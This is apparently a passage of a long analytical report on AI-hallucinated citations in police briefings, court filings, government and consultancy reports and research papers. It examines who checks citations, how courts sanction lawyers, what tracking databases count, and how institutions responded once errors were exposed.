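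Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, did have better information. On December 1 he quoted at length to the committee from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account. In the same session he said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. To catch the error, he had to read the report and also be willing to believe it over the chief constable.

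The invented match probably had little effect on the original decision to exclude the fans. The group made that decision on October 16, after spoken briefings that did not include the inaccuracies that first appeared in the later report. Cooke attributed the force's overstated case to confirmation bias about the fans, and the false material fitted what officers already believed.

The force then gave MPs a false account of where the match came from. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, attributed it to "social media scraping" on December 1 and to a Google search on January 6, when he also told them that the force did not use AI. The committee found that people in the force had disclosed the use of Copilot internally by January 6, but that nobody had told Guildford. He corrected his evidence on January 12 and explained that he had relied on advice. He had repeated a colleague's answer without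 checking its basis, which is also how the match got into the report.

In August 2026 the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford and four others. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings, and that the officer who led work on compiling the report failed to ensure it was accurate. It is also examining how Guildford and another officer oversaw the document. The watchdog has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. If the allegations are correct, at least four people had some responsibility for the report, and the one who knew that part of it came from an AI search did not keep that part out.

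## Court filings, where one person must sign

Nobody in Tromsø had final responsibility for quality, and Deloitte never said who had checked its citations. A named lawyer signs each court filing, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can punish that lawyer. If personal responsibility were enough to make people check their sources, false citations should be rare in court filings.

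### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing makes a certification under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, has a very similar rule. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, one of its judges, explained it in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order about an AI-assisted brief. The signatory certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments are "warranted by existing law", which does not include invented cases. The signatory can ask a paralegal to check the citations but remains responsible for the result, and the law firm normally shares that responsibility.

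The rule requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer almost certainly breaks the rule by citing a case without opening it, but not necessarily by misunderstanding a case they have read.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England based a similar duty on lawyers' professional obligations. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. In a case the court heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the cases he cited did not exist.

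The first famous breach was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers had kept defending the citations after their opponent reported that the cases did not exist, and the judge found that they had acted in bad faith.

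### From the drafter to the signatory

The person who signs a brief often hasn't written it. American courts commonly require an out-of-town lawyer to work with a local one, who may sign a document that arrives nearly finished. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described one such case in a January 2026 ruling. A new lawyer in a New York office helped prepare a memorandum using AI. The senior lawyer supervising the work did not read the cases it cited, and asked local counsel to sign and file it. The judge's staff found invented citations in the memorandum. The senior lawyer then fired the new one, but did not explain to the judge why she hadn't read the cases herself.

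More signatures don't necessarily mean more checking. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. It released one from further sanctions and punished the others according to their roles. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) reproduces the instruction to ChatGPT behind some of the false material: take the role of a judge and write an order denying the opponent's motion, "with caselaw support". ChatGPT attributed favourable statements to a real case that did not contain them. The instruction fixed the conclusion before any research began, so the people who signed the draft were bound to welcome what it said.

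Judges sometimes sympathise with a signatory who had little time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in Delaware's federal court in which three lawyers broke the rules, but only two had to pay $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him seems fair, but it means that a late draft can partly excuse a signature, even though lateness is one of the main reasons nobody checks.

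### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. His database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the people who submitted the material had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The share without a lawyer is higher in Canada, where National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) reports that courts flagged fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026. The person responsible was self-represented in 113 of them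 (82%). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for Britain, which has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

The numbers for lawyers are still large, even though lawyers have the training and the databases to check a citation. Vaquill counted four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

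Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. It leaves out false citations that no one noticed or that the judge noticed and ignored. Many entries record only a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctions. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

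Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier total of documented hallucinations by the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, warns that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI or cited precedent, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk in a brief that a model drafted.

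### Why a falling count is hard to read

In April 2026 Charlotin was still seeing the rate increase. He told OPB (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026) that ten cases had recently come from ten courts on one day. The quarterly figures have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He has built a citation checker, so he has no commercial reason to play the problem down.

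Some of the decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then, an increase of a third. If the third quarter of 2026 grew by as much, it would end up at about 500, more than the first quarter has now. The fourth quarter is on course for only about 200, which is harder to explain by late additions, though it is also the least complete. Courts also take time to rule, and the Delaware brief that Will ruled on in July 2026 dated from January.

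To tell whether AI-assisted filings are becoming safer, a researcher would need to divide the number of false citations by the number of AI-assisted filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) offers some information on the second number. It examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. Their average filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that didn't use a standard court form. After subtracting the share that the same test flagged in older complaints, Cohen-Sasson found that 13.9% of the newer ones looked AI-written. The flagged complaints also contained more citations, so each had more that could be false.

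Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, found a similar rise in self-representation, to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran 1,600 court documents through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors wrongly flag many non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased text. Those are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures, but detector error is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase. Much of the growth in entries for self-represented people could therefore come from wider use of AI, with no change in how often filings go wrong.

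The cause of the increase is less clear for lawyers. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. Over the same period, Charlotin's monthly entries for American lawyers more than doubled. If the students are typical, new users alone can't explain that, but people who already used AI may have started using it for more of their work. Judges, clerks and opponents have also learned what to look for, and readers send Charlotin cases he would otherwise miss. To separate these causes, somebody would have to check every citation in a random sample of each year's filings, including filings no court complained about.

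### Three firms with AI policies

The Delaware brief came from Richards, Layton & Finger, a firm that had prepared for this risk. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the court's final decision of November 2026. The firm's policy told experienced lawyers to check AI output for errors and gaps, and over 200 staff had taken a course on AI ethics. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

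The other side found fictitious citations and fabricated quotations within five days. Rollo filed a corrected brief the day after they reported the errors, but according to Will's order, he had mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 case to support the claim that company managers usually have a financial stake in the companies they serve. That case is about using corporate money for personal benefit and contains no such claim. Rollo insisted in a further letter that the cited cases were real and supported his arguments. By then he had been told exactly which passages to doubt, so the original deadline can't explain why the false statements survived.

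Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She spared the firm because she considered its policy and training exceptional circumstances. This gives firms a reason to write policies and train people, which is probably good, but firms benefit whether or not anyone follows the policy on a particular brief.

A partner at Binnall Law Group read the cases cited in an AI-drafted motion but missed the motion's false quotations. The firm was representing a former Homeland Security official in a lawsuit over federal layoffs. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports the declarations its lawyers filed in May 2026. The partner, Jason Greaves, had Claude draft the motion because of "tight time constraints" and sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking. He looked at the cited cases to confirm that they applied, but wrote that he "did not double check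 the quotations". He had not used AI to draft a brief before. The firm's founder told the court that the firm had policies on AI use and would add training in verification.

Greaves sensibly checked whether the cases were relevant, which is more than many signatories do. The associate's work is harder to judge because the published account leaves out what the fact-check covered. A partner who asks for a fact-check may assume it includes quotations, while the associate may think the partner is reading the cases.

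The New York State Bar Association describes how a law firm's AI policy failed in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case. A recently qualified lawyer had drafted a memorandum with false citations, although she and her two supervisors had attended a course on the ethics of AI. The firm then restricted its staff to one approved AI product. She used a different one, Grok, and drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations. "I was lazy," she told the court. The judge removed all three lawyers from the case and criticised the supervisors. The first memorandum had given the supervisors good reason to read the cases cited in her next one.

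A rule about which tools staff may use wouldn't have protected the other two firms either. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the American lawyers' entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers. Some lawyers may not realise they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited a case that did not exist to the High Court in 2026. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

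### Invented quotations in real cases

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the errors it was seeing now often took the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The court considered wholly invented cases easier to recognise.

A change in the tools could explain this. Legal research products now often look up real documents and give them to the model before it answers, so the cases it names are more likely to be real. The model still writes the sentences about those cases, and it can attribute statements to a judge who never made them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

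Lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, and many now search for each case name before filing. A real case with a false quotation passes that check. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case also passes KeyCite, a Westlaw service that shows whether a decision is still good law, and that a quick skim may confirm that the case is in the right area of law. Greaves's review of the Binnall motion was roughly this kind of check.

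Evidence for the shift still comes mostly from what judges and lawyers have noticed. An analysis of Charlotin's database, published on the website Social Science Space, found that fabricated citations were still the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That may be partly because fabricated citations are easier to catch. Anyone can quickly check whether a case exists, but a judge has to read the case to see that a lawyer has misdescribed it. If errors are shifting from fabricated cases to misdescribed ones, courts will miss more of them, and the database could record fewer errors without filings becoming any more accurate.

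Corrections can turn one type of error into the other. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute over a winery, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that the cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up. When Rollo removed the quotation marks from his brief, he similarly turned false quotations into false paraphrases, which are harder to spot.

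### When the ruling contains the error

If the person who signs a filing misses an error, the opponent can still catch it, or the judge can if the opponent misses it too. In a 2026 immigration case, government lawyers cited a decision called *Taylor v. Hott*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes how the judge looked up the reference and found a commercial arbitration case there instead.

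Judges sometimes miss the false material too. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes how a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in 2025. The trial judge's order appears to be the first known ruling in favour of someone who had seemingly relied on AI-generated citations. Judges in many American courts sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer, much as local counsel sign a finished brief that someone else wrote.

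Judges' own staff can introduce errors as well. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other mistakes. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review. In Canada, National Magazine reports that a 2026 Quebec Superior Court ruling appears to contain fictitious citations, though nobody has established that AI produced them.

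These cases are few, but nobody checks rulings as routinely as opponents check briefs. The losing side has a reason to look for errors, if it can afford an appeal. A false citation in a ruling also does more damage than one in a brief, because later lawyers can cite the ruling as a genuine source. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once.

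Most official reports have even less protection against errors than court filings, because there is no opposing party to check them. The people a report affects may not have its sources or a reason to open them. Specialists who happened to look exposed the Deloitte and Tromsø errors.

### Whether punishment makes lawyers check

Most fines are small. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed a sum of money and 116 listed a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in *Couvrette*, and most of it was for the other side's legal fees.

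Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. A $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if skipping it would lead to a fine more than one time in five. The real chance must be much lower, because many drafts contain no false citation and courts don't catch or fine every one that does. A lawyer who cared only about fines might rationally skip the check.

Other consequences are more serious. A federal prosecutor in North Carolina, Rudy Renfer, lost his job after 17 years, and Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* quotes the judge describing his reputation as "in tatters". Calvert reports that a Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer, T. Michael Morgan, appear in a case in 2026. A Wyoming court had sanctioned Morgan the year before over filings that cited eight nonexistent cases generated by his firm's own AI platform.

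Even a direct warning doesn't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports on an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another invented precedent and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, a lawyer filed more invented cases after the opponent pointed out six in his first brief, bringing the total to 23. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. These examples show that punishment can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because lawyers who read about them and start checking never appear in the database.

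The trend doesn't show whether penalties deter lawyers either. Entries involving lawyers rose steeply while penalties were increasing, but AI use was rising too. If the recent fall is real, better models, fear of sanctions or both could explain it. One test would be to compare lawyers with self-represented people over the same months. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers risk their licences, so a faster fall among lawyers would be some evidence that discipline works.

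Penalties deter least when the person signing believes someone else has already checked the filing. Rollo had assigned the check to two people. A larger fine might have made him look again, but only if he had doubted their work. Laboratory experiments on accountability can isolate that effect better than court records.

Courts also disagree about how severe to be, so it is hard for a lawyer to know which response to expect. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, only reprimanded one lawyer, partly because it had not previously warned the profession about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. When a brief contained what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, the Seventh Circuit merely reminded lawyers to take care. That same week, a Texas bankruptcy judge ordered a lawyer and his clients to pay nearly $30,000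 in fees.

Judges more consistently go easier on lawyers who admit what happened. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers for six months and made a similar remark. This leniency encourages lawyers to be honest once somebody has found an error, which helps the court find the rest, but it gives them little extra reason to check before filing.

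Some courts have tried requiring a promise separate from the lawyer's usual signature. New York's model rule asks lawyers to ensure that a filing contains no fabricated material. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The second wording is better suited to invented quotations because it covers whether a case is cited accurately as well as whether it exists. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. Lawyers already certify their filings under Rule 11, and one who signs without reading the cases can sign a second statement without reading them either.

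A certificate might do more if the signer had to state how the filing was prepared and checked. After the errors in Rollo's brief were discovered, Will ordered him to state who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases they had used and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. A lawyer who had to answer those questions before filing would find out whether anyone had opened the cases.

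## How errors come to light and what institutions do next

An official report has no opposing side to check it, so a false reference usually comes to light only if an outsider happens to look it up and tells someone.

### Who finds the errors

Muhammad Azam, an academic in Lahore, came across a World Bank report on obesity in a WhatsApp group for sports scientists. He had studied predatory journals, which publish papers for a fee with little real review, and someone in the group mentioned that the report cited publications he knew to be suspect. He looked more closely and found several problematic references. Retraction Watch, a site that covers retractions and research misconduct, then checked the report's 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the papers did not exist (*World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*, 2025). The World Bank had published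 the report in March 2025 and took it down in December, after Retraction Watch asked about it.

The researchers named in a false reference can recognise it most easily, if they ever see it. Deloitte credited invented papers to real researchers in a 526-page health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an investigation by the local news site The Independent, quotes two of those researchers, Martha MacLeod and Gail Tomblin Murphy. The plan had been public for six months by then, and neither seems to have complained before a journalist contacted them.

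In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar automatically alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference. Many government reports probably aren't indexed in a way that would trigger such an alert.

Some false references name no real author who could object. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in research papers and found that the authors named in hallucinated ones were 22.2% less likely to match anyone with a publication record. Those who did match had published 68.8% more than the authors in comparable real references. People who have published that much are probably less likely to notice one more citation.

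Other people look for errors because they are already in a dispute with the institution. Tyronne McCrindle runs the civil rights group Article One. In his *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recalls that he had been asking the minister to extend the public consultation on South Africa's draft AI policy when he heard that it cited a fictitious journal. He checked the reference list, found six sources that seemed fabricated, and gave the minister this as a further reason for more time. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) credits the news outlet News24 with the discovery.

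Companies that sell detection tools also choose what they examine. GPTZero has examined papers from leading machine learning conferences and reports by large consultancies, where errors are likely to attract attention. Campaigners, journalists and detection companies may never examine a report from an obscure agency on an uncontested subject.

### What reviewers learn from their misses

A reviewer who approves a report with a false reference usually hears nothing, just as they would if the report were sound. Suppose that one in ten of the reports a reviewer approves contains a false reference, and that outsiders expose one in twenty of those. The reviewer would then hear about a miss once in every 200 reports on average, or once in nearly 17 years at one report a month. Every report that draws no complaint looks like evidence that the checks are good enough.

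Even after a scandal, the people involved may not learn which check failed. In August 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. The next month, Radio-Canada reported that it contained at least 15 fake citations. The two professors who chaired it told CBC that they "don't know where the errors were made" and could only assume it was within government. According to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, the education department later hinted that they were right. If so, the false references may have entered the text after its authors had finished checking it, in which case the authors could not prevent such errors by changing how they work.

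Research publishing provides a rare measurement of how many errors review removes. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints with references they couldn't match to any real work and compared them with the versions journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Authors, peer reviewers, editors and typesetters had together removed about 15%, and some of those may have been cut for other reasons, such as a length limit. Few of the people involved would ever have learned that the remaining references were hallucinated.

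Reviewers can also rate a paper highly when its sources are invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that some submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, averaged 8 out of 10 despite fabricated citations. The reviewers may well have been right about the research, but their ratings don't show whether anyone opened the sources.

An organisation can get feedback on its reviewing by running its own checks. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations from three language-processing conferences, about half of them from the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL, another of the three, then found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks in 2026. Peer reviewers had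 accepted all of those papers, so the organisers could now tell them what they missed.

### How institutions responded

| Document | Who exposed the errors | What the institution did |
|---|---|---|
| White House report on children's health, May 2025 | Journalists | Called them "formatting issues" and posted a revised version |
| Newfoundland Education Accord, August 2025 | Radio-Canada | Took it offline and hired a firm to check every reference |
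| Newfoundland health staffing plan, May 2025 | The Independent | Asked Deloitte to check its own work |
| World Bank obesity report, March 2025 | An academic and Retraction Watch | Removed it for review |
| Two ENISA threat reports, 2025 | University researchers | Admitted the errors and corrected some links in a revised version |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | News24 and a campaigner | Withdrew it and began again |

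South Africa went furthest. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew its entire draft AI policy on April 26, 16 days after publication. His department had acknowledged discrepancies in the references but initially maintained that they did not affect the policy's substance (Madhomu, 2026). SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

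The department has since suspended two officials as a precaution, which is not a finding of fault. *Virtue of necessity* (Creamer, 2026) reports that an independent panel chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman will oversee the new draft. Malatsi also promised MPs an internal policy on responsible AI use and a review of how the department develops policy (Molefe, 2026, *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*).

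At a September conference that Schutters attended (*Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026), Malatsi later said that he and his office had been "very, very robust" in their feedback to the department from the first draft onwards. Another of his comments became the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. The two remarks are compatible, because a minister's office can argue over every proposal in a policy and still assume that the department has checked the references. The Cabinet had also approved the document for public comment, but nobody would expect ministers to look up the journals it cited.

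The government now plans to have a new draft ready by March 2027, almost a year after the first. That is a long delay for six known false sources out of 67, but the department could not have known on April 26 that there were only six, and withdrawing a consultation draft is easier than withdrawing a policy already in force.

The White House treated similar errors as minor. Its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that did not exist and got authors and journals wrong. iAfrica reports that the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called these formatting issues, and that a revised version appeared a few hours later. Formatting problems can garble an author's name, but they don't usually create citations to nonexistent studies. The Washington Post also found web addresses containing "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT can leave behind. A few hours is enough time to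 replace some references, but hardly enough to check whether the claims citing them are true.

Newfoundland and Labrador hired Brack and Brine, an outside editing firm, to review all the references in its Education Accord. For its health plan, it asked Deloitte, which had written the plan, to do the checking, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. Deloitte could consult its own drafts and notes, but unlike Brack and Brine, it had its own work to defend, which gave it a reason to conclude that the damage was small.

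The province also involved Deloitte in its response to the press. For *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, Brake (2026) obtained emails showing that a draft statement had been marked as approved by the health minister, her deputy and "Deloitte". Deloitte then asked for a small edit. The minister was uncomfortable with the statement and eventually wrote her own. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review, but it blacked out the drafts, so outsiders cannot compare them.

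Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its accounting regulator. The regulator decided to investigate, but told him in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with it. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered but played no part in the report. Bruce objects that the report uses only the name "Deloitte" until its last page, so the consultants benefit from the reputation of accountants whose rules they don't have to follow.

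The regulator may well be right about its powers, since it was set up to oversee accounting and the plan was management consulting. But that leaves consultants without the oversight lawyers face from courts, which can question and punish them. Punishment might not have made the next consultant more careful, but an investigation could have shown who checked the citations and whether that person had the sources.

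ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, admitted to errors in two of its threat reports. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, says that the revised version of one report corrected some of its links. The World Bank told Retraction Watch that it would republish its report with a note describing any corrections. It did not answer a question about how it reviews reports, although that answer would have been more useful to other institutions than the corrections.

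### Whether the findings survive

Institutions often say that false citations don't affect their conclusions, and often do so before they have finished reviewing or correcting the document. South Africa's department said so while it was still reviewing its references. Bernard Davis, then Newfoundland's education minister, said the Education Accord's text and recommendations were unaffected, months before the province expected to finish a corrected version. Deloitte also stood by its health plan, as it had stood by its report for the Australian government.

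They may sometimes be right. Newfoundland's health department says that the health plan's long-term value lies in a model for forecasting staff needs, and that the false citations did not affect the model. This is correct if the model runs on workforce data and none of its inputs came from the invented papers. The department could show this by publishing the list of inputs.

Deloitte cited one of the invented papers as evidence that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. Hardly anyone would doubt this, and a real study probably exists. To keep the sentence, Deloitte would need to find one, read it and cite it.

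Deloitte also stated in the plan that paying staff to join and remain has "inherent cost savings benefits", because it costs less than recruiting and training replacements. It attributed this to a study of nurses by MacLeod's team. MacLeod told The Independent that the team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Deloitte cited another invented paper for the claim that hiring locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Both claims might be true, but a province deciding how to spend its recruitment budget would want evidence for them, and those references provide none. The forecasting model doesn't help, because it could presumably predict a shortage of nurses without showing whether bonuses are the cheapest way to prevent one.

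Somebody other than the drafter could test the general claim by marking every sentence that relied on a false reference and tracing each one to the recommendations it supports. A recommendation can stand if it has other supporting evidence; otherwise, the institution has to find some or drop it. An early draft that already contains the recommendation would show that it didn't come from the false source, but not that it was right. The institution might have added the reference only to make a settled decision look researched.

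Replacing the reference is not enough, because someone who searches for a source that supports an existing sentence will tend to find one, much as Deloitte found real publications by the same authors for its Australian report. A fair test would include searching for studies that found the opposite.

Invented references also cast some doubt on the genuine ones around them. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers leaned towards prolific and highly cited authors, as the hallucinated ones did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model had recommended many of the real ones too. If the people citing them never read them, some will be misattributed. Deleting the 15 fake citations from a report would leave those misattributions in place while making the report look more trustworthy.

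### How much goes unseen

Known scandals can't show how many official reports contain false references, because nobody knows how many reports outsiders have checked and found sound. The exposed reports are also unusual because they tend to be expensive or politically contested, and most cited works that don't exist, which is the easiest kind of error to prove.

Errors in a report with few readers may go unnoticed. The World Bank's report had been downloaded 133 times before it was taken down. If each download had gone to a different reader with a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a false reference, there would be about a 74% chance that someone would report one. If each reader's chance were 0.1%, the overall chance would be about 12%.

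Error rates are easier to estimate for research papers, because researchers can check millions of them at once. *Fabricated citations*, the Lancet audit of biomedical research by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), examined nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some accounts give a figure of one in 176, which is the number of fabricated references divided by the number of papers. It overstates the share of papers affected because some have several. Fortune (2026) notes that most affected papers had only one or two, which makes carelessness a more likely explanation than deliberate fraud.

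Zhao and colleagues used a different method and found far higher numbers. They searched large databases for the title of every academic reference and measured how many they couldn't match. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure journals, so they counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 across four collections of papers. In August 2025, hallucinated references made up an estimated 0.21% of all references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on the Social Science Research Network.

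Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references there for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. Topaz and colleagues checked only the archive's open-access papers, but the gap remains when the results are expressed as a share of references. Their findings for late 2025 work out at about 0.013% of the references they checked, roughly a twentieth of the share Zhao and colleagues estimate.

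The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the US medical library gives each article it indexes. An invented article often has no such number, so their audit would have skipped it. Their flags were correct 91% of the time, but they did not measure how many fabrications they missed. Zhao and colleagues could have overcounted if authors have started citing more genuine works that the databases don't contain. As Badalova and Mayr point out, neither study proves that AI produced any particular false reference.

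Faulty detection software can create a scandal by wrongly flagging references as fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in 50 surveys of research on language models. Redoing the analysis from the surveys' source files reduced the rate to about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications were errors in how the software extracted and classified references.

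Zhao and colleagues argue that false references are probably more common in government reports, legal filings and corporate documents than in science, because those fields lack comparable indexes and layers of editorial review. They did not measure this, and some of their results suggest the opposite. Hallucinated references were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with little publishing experience, whereas a large official report often has many contributors and a budget for checking. The Tromsø and Deloitte cases show that contributors and a budget don't guarantee a check, but they don't establish whether these resources generally make up for the missing indexes and editorial review.

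Official reports also rely heavily on material that both audits left out, such as websites, policy documents and other reports. Retraction Watch checked 32 of the 218 such references in the World Bank report and could not find or verify at least 14 (44%), compared with 9% of the academic articles. Old web pages move and disappear, so many of the 14 may have been genuine. But a reviewer who checks only the academic references in an official report may be skipping most of the list, including the entries where a false reference is hardest to distinguish from a dead link.

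A government could estimate roughly how often its reviewers miss false references by picking a few hundred reports at random from everything it published in a year and having somebody check every reference, including those to sources that no index covers. It could then share the estimate with its reviewers.

### What the new rules cover

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its tendering documents after the health plan scandal. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the province can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Brake reports that the province made the change, although iAfrica, which quotes the wording, attributes it to the Canadian government.

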